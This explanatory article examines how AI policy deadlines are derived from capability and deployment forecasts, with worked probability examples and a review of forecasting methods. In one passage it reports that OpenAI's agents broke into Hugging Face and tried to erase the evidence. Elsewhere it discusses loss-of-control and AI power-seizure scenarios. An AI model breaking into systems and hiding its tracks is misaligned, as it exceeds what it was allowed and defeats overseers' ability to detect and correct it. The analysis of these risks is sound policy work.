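# Timing AI policy by deployment forecasts: how the deadlines are derived and how reliable they are

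## What does it mean to time AI policy by a forecast?

Timing AI policy by a forecast means estimating when AI systems will be able to do something, or when many people will be using them to do it, and aiming to have a law, treaty or agency working before then. Governments more often regulate a technology after its harms have appeared. Some researchers, company executives and legislators think waiting that long is too risky for AI, and they tend to state their estimates as an amount of time left. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave governments eighteen months to act in *The case for targeted regulation*. Others speak of a few years or about a decade.

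One of the shortest estimates of how long lawmakers have to act on AI comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He and other experts briefed members of the US Congress behind closed doors on 16 September 2026. Asked how long they had, he said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act Before AI Becomes Harder To Control* (2026), which relayed a report by NBC News. He said predictions used to put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, thirty or fifty years away, but many researchers now expect it in only a few years. He added that AI has begun to design better AI, and that things will get out of control unless governments step in.

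An answer of this kind packs three claims into one number:

1. A capability will arrive by some date. For Hinton this is superintelligence, within a few years.
2. The capability will have certain effects by some date. For Hinton, people lose control of AI.
3. Policy made after that will be too late. Hinton puts the limit at about September 2027.

If superintelligence is a few years off, a one-year deadline needs a further reason. Perhaps humans will lose control earlier, while AI systems are still only improving their successors. Or perhaps Congress needs most of the remaining time to write a law and put it into force. Deriving a deadline from an arrival date therefore requires estimating, among other things, how long lawmaking takes.

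A forecaster can correctly predict when an AI capability will arrive and still set the wrong deadline for policy. Suppose someone predicts that an AI system will do a junior lawyer's research by 2030, and concludes that a retraining law must be in force by then. If the system arrives on time but law firms take fifteen years to reorganise around it, the deadline was far too early. A deadline can also be wrong when both the capability and the harm arrive on schedule, because a government may still succeed by acting afterwards. This can happen when a company runs a model on its own servers and can withdraw it, but it is much less likely once thousands of people have copied the model's files.

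The claim that later action would come too late is also the hardest to check, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. If a law comes into force in time and no disaster follows, the law may have worked, or the danger may never have existed. A review of an old deadline therefore has to assess separately whether the technology arrived when forecast, whether it had the predicted effects, and whether later action would have failed.

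### Capability, deployment and transformation

The first two claims often blur because forecasters use one word, usually AGI, for events that may lie years apart. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the US research organisation RAND, separate three stages. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, RAND discloses; the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The stages are:

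- **Capability existence**, or capability arrival: the first time that an AI system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment:** the point at which the capability becomes part of widely used products or ways of working, before broad effects on society appear.
- **Onset of societal transformation:** the point at which AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states, on a significant scale.

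Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct. The two forecasts would contradict each other only if the economist denied that the capability could exist by 2030, or if the computer scientist expected the economy to change as soon as it existed. They may disagree about how long it takes to get from the first stage to the last. Electricity took decades, while software can reach millions of people in weeks, and the RAND researchers warn against assuming that AI will take as long as electricity did.

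Even the first stage can be hard to date. A test can show that a model can do a narrow task, but laboratory tests may not reliably reveal the broad abilities that worry people most. Some frameworks therefore add an earlier marker, the computing power used to train a model, which officials can observe more easily. The RAND team treats this marker as only a rough aid, because the same amount of computing does not always yield the same capability and developers can adjust their training to stay under a threshold.

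The stage that matters depends on the policy. A system that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software can do damage before it has many users, so Sarma and colleagues would time security measures by capability. They add that such dangers may come from systems that fall short of AGI on any definition, so a forecaster could predict the harm correctly and still be wrong about AGI. Governments can time labour and education policy by the economic effects, which leave them more time to watch and adjust. A ministry would be using the wrong forecast if it timed unemployment insurance reform by the computer scientist's 2030, or rules on dangerous models by the economist's 2045.

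This affects what people recommend. The review cites wargames from 2024 in which players' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how soon they expected it. Joel Predd, Matt Chessen and Gregory Smith wrote up the wargames for RAND.

### What a forecast date means

Most careful forecasters spread their belief about when a capability will arrive over many years, as a probability distribution. They might see a small chance that it arrives next year and a larger chance that it arrives within five. The single year quoted in speeches, such as 2030, is usually the median of that distribution, the date by which the forecaster thinks the capability is as likely as not to have arrived.

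Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about when machines would outperform people at every task. The median was 2047, which means that the researchers, taken together, put half of the probability before the end of that year and half after it. It does not mean that they expected such machines in 2047 or thought it the most likely year. The figure is also sensitive to wording. The same survey gave a median of 2116, 69 years later, for the "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

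A median date leaves out much of what policymakers need to know. Two forecasters could both give a median of 2047, while one sees a 2 per cent chance of arrival before 2032 and the other sees a 25 per cent chance. They should give a government quite different advice about the next five years. If the forecast is sound, a government that finishes its preparations exactly on the median date has an even chance of being too late. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how bad it would be to be late, which has to be judged separately from the forecast.

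Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave two points on such a distribution at a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026. As NTV reported in *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir"* (2026), he sees a high risk that people lose control of AI within three years, and a risk too large to ignore within the next six to twelve months. His beliefs therefore support a deadline of three years or of a few months, depending on how much risk the listener will accept. Hinton called the assessment worrying and recalled that he himself had said AI might surpass human intelligence within ten years. Christiano's estimates are about losing control of AI, while Hinton's is about AI reaching a level of capability, which he had only called possible, so the two conflict less directly than they seem to.

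Senator John Kennedy, the one Republican at Hinton's briefing in September, extended the argument to a lower probability. He said Congress should take it seriously if there were even a 1 per cent chance that AI would become a species of its own, superior to people and dangerous to them. The South Korean broadcaster SBS News reported the remark in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). The position is coherent, but it doesn't set a date on its own, because a 1 per cent threshold could justify acting in almost any year. A legislator also still has to decide how much to spend on a danger he thinks improbable.

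All of this assumes that the stated probabilities deserve some trust, and the usual test for that is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Judging this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, because if she gave a single event a 10 per cent chance and it happened, she may have been wrong, or it may have been one of the one-in-ten cases.

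Forecasters of AGI have no comparable track record. Sarma and colleagues credit the forecasting platform Metaculus with strong calibration on questions that have come due, but AGI is a single event that had not occurred when they wrote. Skill at short-range, exact questions, such as whether a model will score above 90 per cent on a named test by next year, does not guarantee skill at long-range, vague ones. It is also unclear whose judgement should count for more. AI researchers know the technology but are not trained forecasters, while practised forecasters lack the researchers' technical knowledge, and the RAND team finds no empirical basis for weighting one group against the other. People can check the record on nearer questions and on older deadlines that have since passed.

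### The policy window and the political opening

Writers who say that time is short often speak of a "window", a word they use in two senses. One is the policy window, the period in which action can still take effect before the harm or change it addresses. The third claim in a deadline is about when this window closes. Anthropic used the word in this sense when it warned, alongside its eighteen-month deadline, that the window for preventing risks was closing fast.

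The other sense comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who tried to explain in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why legislatures take up some proposals and leave others for years. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government and the public mood. When the three come together, a proposal has a better chance of becoming law. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* stresses that this chance is brief. “Political opening” is a clearer name for such a moment. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, which summarises Kingdon, lists four reasons one ends (the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single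 proposal emerges), and the state of the technology is not among them.

Washington had an opening of this kind in September 2026. Over the summer, news had spread that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had tried to erase the evidence. Hinton called it a "little Chernobyl". SBS News reported that leaders of both parties then went back to AI bills that others had proposed earlier, much as Kingdon would have expected, since the proposals already existed when the problem arose. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wrote a bill in response to the breach. It would require developers of powerful models to keep the technical means to shut them down, and would let the government order a shutdown. Lieu hoped for progress in the short session after the November elections. But Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee in charge, could not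 say whether the parties would agree, and when Kennedy tried to rush through a separate shutdown bill, Senator Rand Paul blocked it by refusing unanimous consent.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, uses "window" in both senses. His title, his request that Congress act before it adjourns, and his closing lines, in which the window is open "for now", are about politics. In between, he describes a closing window for setting up safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it, which is a statement about technology.

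A political opening can close after an election and reopen after the next accident, whereas a policy window closes permanently if the harm is irreversible. A call to act "before the window closes" may therefore rest on a forecast of AI progress or on a guess about how long the public will stay interested, and evidence against one is not evidence against the other. Advocates also have a motive to blend the two, since "pass this while people care" is a weaker argument than "pass this before it becomes impossible". Attention doesn't necessarily lead to a decision, either. European Union leaders heard Hinton in Dublin on 13 November 2026, at their first in-depth discussion of AI, and agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. That date is nearly five months into the year that Hinton had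 given Congress.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments need forecasts because acting too early is risky, as is acting too late. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can steer it easily but does not understand what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, firms have built on it and people depend on it, so steering it is slow and expensive.

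A forecast is one way to loosen the dilemma, because it predicts some of what policymakers would otherwise learn later from experience. How much this helps depends on how detailed the forecast is. A legislator can get a date from "AGI by 2030", but not which tests to require or from whom.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. It could not see exactly what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law written then, he argues, might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that later legislators would have evidence.

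By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws had, in his words, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He now wants outside experts to test all models above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants the government to be able to block models that fail. Amodei is an interested party, since Anthropic would have to obey such a law and would also help design it. His account is still a fair description of the dilemma from an insider's view, including the risk of waiting. He fears that current government measures lag at least a year behind the technology.

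Amodei also writes that more powerful systems might one day call for controls like those on nuclear materials, but that drafting them today would repeat the mistake of legislating in detail in 2024. On this view, the dilemma returns with each new level of capability. He thinks AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a match for a whole country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to pass a law. If he is right about the pace, there may be very little time between when a danger is clear enough to legislate for and when legislation comes too late.

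## How is a deadline for policy worked out from a deployment forecast?

Amodei's worry about Congress compares how fast AI becomes dangerous with how fast lawmakers respond. Turning a comparison like his into a deadline takes three estimates:

- the date on which the capability arrives;
- the deployment lag, the time from arrival until the capability is in the kind of use that the policy has to govern;
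- the policy lead time, which runs from the decision to act until a rule, treaty or institution works in practice.

Together they give the last date on which work can begin and still finish in time:

> latest start date = capability arrival + deployment lag − policy lead time

Suppose an AI system that can do most of an accountant's work arrives in 2030, firms take six years to hand the work over to it, and a government needs five years to build a retraining programme. Accountants would lose their jobs in large numbers in 2036, so the government could start as late as 2031, a year after the system arrives. Now suppose the system arriving in 2030 can break into power grids. One malicious user is enough to cause an attack, so the lag between the system's arrival and the harm is close to zero. If the government again needs five years to prepare, it had to start by 2025. When the start date has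 already passed, a government can look for a faster measure, even if it is weaker, or try to delay the system's release.

If the forecast is for AGI, the lag can even be negative, because a less capable system may do the harm first.

Adding up three best guesses treats them as independent. Sarma and colleagues point out that very capable systems might speed up their own deployment, in which case an early arrival would mean a short lag. Lead times may shrink too, because frightened legislators tend to move faster. Some policies, such as a treaty that limits the training of large models, aim to change the arrival date. Optimistic forecasts can also change it by attracting money and talent, which may speed up development. The RAND researchers therefore want forecasters to estimate how the dates would shift under different policies.

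### From dates to probabilities

Nobody knows any of the three terms exactly. A careful planner gives each one a probability distribution and works out the chance of being in time:

> chance of being in time = P(capability arrival + deployment lag > today + policy lead time)

P is the probability that the statement in brackets is true. If work begins later, its start date replaces "today", so the planner can calculate how much each year of delay lowers the chance of success. The deadline is the date on which that chance falls below a level the planner has chosen.

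The numbers in this example are invented. Harmful deployment (arrival plus lag) comes in 3, 7, 12 or 25 years, with probabilities of 20, 30, 30 and 20 per cent. Policy takes five years. If work starts now, the policy is ready in year 5 and is too late only if the harm comes in year 3, so the chance of being in time is 80 per cent. If work starts in three years, the policy is ready in year 8 and is also too late for harm in year 7, so the chance drops to 50 per cent.

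A planner who starts as late as the mean forecast date allows has a 50 per cent chance of being too late. The mean of the four dates is 11.3 years (0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 25), and subtracting five years for the policy leaves 6.3 years before work would have to start. The mean is high largely because of the 25-year case, which contributes 5 of the 11.3 years but does not make the nearer dates less likely.

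The lead time is usually uncertain too. Suppose it is either two years or eight, with equal chance, so that the average is still five. The chances of being in time become:

| Work starts | Lead time of 5 years | Lead time of 2 or 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 75% |
| In 3 years | 50% | 65% |
| In 6.3 years | 50% | 35% |

Starting now does slightly worse than before, because a policy that takes eight years would miss a harm in year 7. Starting in three years does better than before, because a policy that takes two years would still be ready in year 5. A planner who used the average lead time would put the loss from a three-year delay at 30 percentage points, when it is 10.

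A policy that takes five years to put in place won't help if the harm comes in three, so a government or company needs measures it can put in place quickly in case that happens. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), makes this point about AI developers. It treats a wide range of arrival dates as plausible, including dates before 2030, for a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It therefore argues that developers should have an "anytime" approach to safety, which they could adopt if that system came early.

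### How much extra an early start may cost

A higher chance of being in time may still not be worth its price. Let L be the loss if the policy comes too late, and C the extra cost of acting now instead of in three years. With a five-year lead time, the expected costs are:

- acting now: C + 0.2L
- waiting three years: 0.5L

Acting now is better if C + 0.2L is less than 0.5L, so C must be below 0.3L. If being late would cost a country $100 billion, it should be willing to pay up to $30 billion extra to start early. In general, the break-even cost is the loss multiplied by how much waiting reduces the chance of being in time. With the uncertain lead time in the table, waiting reduces that chance by only 10 percentage points, and the break-even cost falls to $10 billion.

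This rule assumes that a timely policy prevents the whole loss and a late one prevents none of it. If a timely policy would prevent only half the loss, the limit falls by half, to 15 per cent of L.

C is difficult to estimate. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies bear more easily than start-ups, obstacles to open-source development, and research that nobody pursues and so nobody can count. C would be higher still for a far-reaching treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one. Its drafters concede that the treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

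L is just as open to dispute. If the loss is human extinction, almost any cost falls under the limit, and the RAND team warns that this kind of reasoning can justify nearly any amount of precaution. The break-even rule assumes the danger is real, which is often what people disagree about.

### When waiting brings information

If legislators wait three years, they may learn whether the harm will come, when it will come, and which rules would prevent it. Economists have built formal models of the choice between acting now and waiting.

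Learning the date helps little here. If legislators found out in year 3 that the harm would occur in year 7, they would have four years left for a policy that takes five.

Learning whether the danger exists is worth more. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it doesn't, and that three years of research would settle the matter. A government that waits then avoids paying for an unnecessary policy half the time. If the full cost of the policy is K, whether it starts now or later, acting now has an expected cost of K + 0.1L and waiting has an expected cost of 0.5K + 0.25L. Acting now is therefore better if K is below 0.3L. This is the same 30 per cent limit as before, but it applies to the whole cost of the policy instead of only the extra cost of starting early. If the chance that the danger is real were 10 per cent, K would have to be below about 3 per cent of L.

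A government can often do better by starting now and keeping the option to stop. Much of a long lead time is spent on drafting, consulting and hiring, and companies bear most of their costs only once the rules apply. If the government cancelled in year 3 because research had found no danger, it would waste only its preparatory work. If the danger turned out to be real, it would still have its 80 per cent chance of being in time.

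Legislators may also learn little by waiting if nobody is required to collect the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and they propose fifteen regulatory goals for doing so. They add that calls for better evidence delayed regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s.

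Even labour policy, which can take effect after job losses have been measured, needs early preparation. Sarma and colleagues note that building retraining capacity and improving unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that began this work only when the losses appeared would leave people unprotected in the meantime.

### A published estimate, term by term

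Gaurav Yadav's 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post, *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS agreement take?*, is one of the few attempts to forecast the terms separately. CHARTS is a hypothetical international agreement that another researcher, Oliver Guest, had described that year. Members, including the United States and China, would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with harmful aims, inspect data centres, and keep specialised chips from non-members. Yadav asked whether there was time to get the agreement working before it became useless.

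Governments would not accept such measures in ordinary times, so his lead time begins with a wait for what Guest calls a risk awareness moment. After this point, concern about extreme AI risks among the people who matter is high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. A risk awareness moment resembles Kingdon's political opening, but its definition includes no end point. Yadav considered only policy elites, such as senior legislators and officials, in the United States and China.

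| Step | Yadav's estimate |
|---|---|
| Risk awareness moment | 44% that it was already happening in the US in 2023, 57% in China; 60% that one would come by 2026 |
| Negotiation | About 4 years after the moment |
| Entry into force | 70% within 6 months of agreement |
| Working inspections and enforcement | Another 6 to 12 months, or 1 to 3 with good preparation |
| Agreement loses its use | Probably from about 2 years before transformative AI |
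| Arrival of transformative AI | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2045, 90% only after 2070 |

Transformative AI here means software that could raise world economic growth from 2 or 3 per cent a year to more than 20 per cent. The forecast dates for its arrival come from a literature review that Yadav cites.

He reached the first row by listing considerations for and against and weighting them in an online modelling tool. The results have wide ranges, such as 35 to 53 per cent for the United States. For the negotiations he adopted Guest's four years, although his own first guess was one or two. Guest had looked at how long earlier arms control treaties and other agreements took, and gave a range of two to eight years. The six months for entry into force also come from Guest. They look optimistic compared with a precedent that Yadav cites, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries signed in January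 1993 and which entered into force in April 1997.

To estimate when the policy window would end, Yadav considered three ways the agreement could become useless. AI might stop depending on large numbers of chips, which he thought 20 to 40 per cent likely. AI systems might seize political power, which he thought more than 80 per cent likely within a year of transformative AI. The economy might also come to depend on AI so heavily that regulating it would be too costly. He thought this 60 to 80 per cent likely and placed it about two years before transformative AI, so it sets the earliest likely deadline.

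Yadav concluded that there was at least a 40 per cent chance of enough time. He showed no calculation, and in a closing note he admitted leaving out the reasoning behind his own view of when transformative AI would arrive. His figures do allow a rough reconstruction:

1. If the moment comes in 2026, four years of negotiation and about a year of setting up put a working agreement in 2031.
2. If the agreement loses its use two years before transformative AI, transformative AI must come after 2033.
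3. A straight line between 10 per cent by 2025 and 50 per cent by 2045 gives 26 per cent by 2033, which leaves a 74 per cent chance that it comes later.
4. Multiplying by the 60 per cent chance that the moment comes by 2026 gives 44 per cent.

That is close to his answer, though he may have reached it another way. The multiplication also assumes that the date of the moment and the date of transformative AI are unrelated, which is probably wrong, since rapid AI progress would tend to bring both forward.

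The 44 per cent is only the chance of having enough time. Guest's four years apply if the United States and China negotiate seriously. He thought this about 40 per cent likely, even after risk awareness moments among elites and the public in both countries and a hard push by advocates. Including it would lower the 44 per cent to about 18. Guest's separate article, *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, explains that awareness may not be enough because countries can fail to strike a bargain, and because people who understand the risks better may also see larger benefits and decide to go ahead.

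### Did the moment come by 2026?

Yadav expected the moment to follow from direct briefings of senior legislators, serious incidents, large jumps in capability, or calls by influential people for drastic measures. By autumn 2026 much of this had happened. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Hinton had briefed members of Congress, and Lieu and Moran had written their shutdown bill. In July the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, had already seen signs of agreement between rival states. Its *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) cites frontier risk frameworks from China and the United Arab Emirates and new laws in Brazil and South Korea.

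An enforceable treaty was harder to achieve. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, considers enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for both Washington and Beijing at present. It says the United States prefers to shield its industry from regulation, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. CHARTS would depend on intrusive inspections. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts that at the summit, in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, declared that he was "not here to talk about AI safety", and that the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement.

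Forecasters also doubted that much weaker steps would come soon. In July 2026, the forecast for Metaculus' question *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established?* was 35 per cent. The organization would need at least three members from the G7, the group of large rich democracies, but it would not need Chinese membership or any power to inspect.

Nobody can score Yadav's 60 per cent estimate definitively, because his definition depends on whether extreme measures had become "possible", and people can dispute that even afterwards. The evidence suggests that by autumn 2026 national measures such as shutdown powers had perhaps become possible, but CHARTS probably had not. Even if his estimate missed, a single miss would be weak evidence about his calibration.

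His timetable has become tighter. Even if the moment came in late 2026, the steps in his report would produce a working agreement only in about 2031. The policy window ends two years before the median forecast. With a median of 2045, it ended in 2043, which left twelve years of slack. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was about 2033, which would end the window in about 2031 and leave no slack. This comparison is rough, because Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than the definition of transformative AI.

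### What most published deadlines leave out

Most published deadlines explain much less of the calculation. The RAND team finds that most forecasting methods mainly predict when a capability will arrive, so anyone who relies on them has to add the deployment lag. Advocates often leave out the policy lead time as well. Hinton gave Congress about a year, but the reports of his briefing include no estimate of how long a law would take. Amodei is an exception because he includes the policy lead time.

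It is often unclear what has to happen by the deadline. When Anthropic gave governments eighteen months to act, that could have meant starting work on a law, passing one or enforcing it by then. If a policy takes five years and has to be working in eighteen months, work on it should have begun three and a half years ago.

Speakers also rarely say what risk of being late they would accept, though this choice can move the deadline by years. In the worked example with a five-year lead time, a planner who accepts a 50 per cent chance of being in time can wait almost seven years, while one who wants an 80 per cent chance has to start within two.

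## How are arrival dates forecast, and how accurate have the forecasts been?

Most work on AI deadlines focuses on the capability arrival date, which forecasters estimate in five main ways. They survey experts, pool many people's guesses on a forecasting platform, model the growth of computing power, extend a trend in what AI systems can do, or write a detailed scenario. Their forecasts range from about 2028 to the end of the century, partly because they are not all predicting the same event.

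### Surveys of experts

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors of papers at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The main question is when high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the answers forecast when machines will have this capability. Some respondents name the year by which the chance will reach a given level, such as 50 per cent, while others give the chance for a year that AI Impacts chooses. The group fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

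For the latest round of its survey, in December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results. This may push the survey's date later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth once AI automates AI research.

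The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry figures every month, along with superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests). LEAP also asks about adoption and economic effects, so it is one of the few sources of forecasts for the later stages.

Some LEAP questions have no statistic that could settle them, so panellists predict what the panel itself will say. The answers are easy to misread. The Institute first reported a 23 per cent probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after the blogger titotal criticised it, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. The average expert had actually predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that events most resembled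 the rapid scenario. The average would also have been 23 per cent if every panellist had been certain that exactly 23 per cent would choose that scenario, and in that case none of them would have expected most of the panel to choose it.

### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability distribution for a date, and the site combines the entries into a community forecast. Users can respond to a new model within hours. AI Impacts, by contrast, published its December 2024 answers 21 months later, in September 2026.

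Forecasting platforms need questions with checkable answers, so Metaculus defines AGI as a list of tests. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes its dates earlier than survey dates, because a fixed list is easier to satisfy than a broad definition. In real-money markets on distant questions, a trader who thinks the date is wrong may have to lock up her money for decades to profit from the error. Few people therefore bother to correct it, and a rich participant with a stake in AI companies could move the price.

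Both surveys and platforms collect judgements without requiring anyone to show how they reached them. The remaining methods make the reasoning explicit.

### Models of computing power

The best-known model of this kind is the "Biological Anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. In outline, it works like this:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs.
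2. Estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI system of comparable size.
3. Project how cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets will bring that amount within a developer's reach.
4. Repeat this for a range of assumptions, which gives a probability for each year.

Cotra's model predicts when someone could afford to train such a system, which is a form of capability arrival. Her median was around 2050. Algorithms then improved faster than she had assumed, and budgets also grew faster. Sarma and colleagues cite later analyses that use updated figures in similar models and get about 2030.

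Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in them can move the forecast by decades, depending on how fast computing grows. Developers have increased the computing used to train leading models four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth a year, a brain estimate that is too low by a factor of 1,000 makes the forecast about four years too early. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same error would make it about twenty years too early.

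Tom Davidson extended the approach in 2023 by modeling AI systems as doing part of the research that improves AI. Under a wide range of assumptions, the transition in his model from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can fully replace researchers takes only a few years. The result depends heavily on how quickly AI can take over research tasks, which nobody knows. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic attempt by outsiders to replicate either model.

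Critics most dispute the assumption that a system with as much computing power as a brain would be as capable as one. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models lack a model of the world and the ability to plan, and that more computing power won't provide either. If he is right, the date when developers can afford to train a system with a brain's computing power is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

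### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures what AI systems can do instead of comparing them with the brain. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, known as the system's 50 per cent time horizon.

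METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days (six and a half months) since 2019, and every 89 days (about three months) since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

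To turn this into a date, a forecaster chooses a target length and counts doublings. Five doublings of 320 minutes make about 171 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Counting from November 2025, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon in:

- October 2028, if the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated for 2019 to 2025;
- July 2027, if it doubles every four months;
- February 2027, if it doubles every 89 days.

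A one-month horizon would mean a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result. Employers usually want a higher success rate, and reaching that horizon would not necessarily mean AGI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The best 50 per cent horizon at the time was around ten times that half hour, or more. Forecasters also disagree about what horizon AGI would need, and the trend cannot settle that.

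METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test new models. In 2026 it estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Unless it builds longer tasks, nobody will be able to check whether the forecasts of a one-month horizon come true.

Any extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues at its current rate, which is one of three outcomes that Bengio and colleagues consider plausible for progress up to 2030. They think progress could also slow or stop for lack of data or energy, or speed up sharply because AI helps with AI research.

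### Scenarios

A scenario describes a possible future step by step. The most widely read is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It covers the following years month by month, including new models, their use, the politics around them and the automation of AI research. In one of its two endings, people lose control of AI, and in the other, a few executives and politicians gain unprecedented power. A scenario can therefore show how its writers think capability leads to deployment, and deployment to social effects.

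The date in *AI 2027* is earlier than co-author Scott Alexander's median forecast for AGI, though readers can easily mistake it for a median. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. A detailed story is also less likely than any single event in it, because every added detail has to come true as well.

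The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), it sets out how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, and the team calls it a strategic scenario, not a prediction. A legislator who used the 2040 in its title as a deadline would therefore be misusing it.

### The latest dates and what they refer to

These are the most recent values for the main forecasts and the event each refers to. Both Metaculus questions require a single AI system to pass every test on the list.

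| Forecast | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
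| Same panel, superforecasters | As above | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | AI passes a text-based Turing test, a set of language puzzles and a school maths exam, and learns a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | AI passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car from instructions, and does well on exam questions and programming | October 2032 |
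| Daniel Kokotajlo, around the start of 2026 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Scott Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

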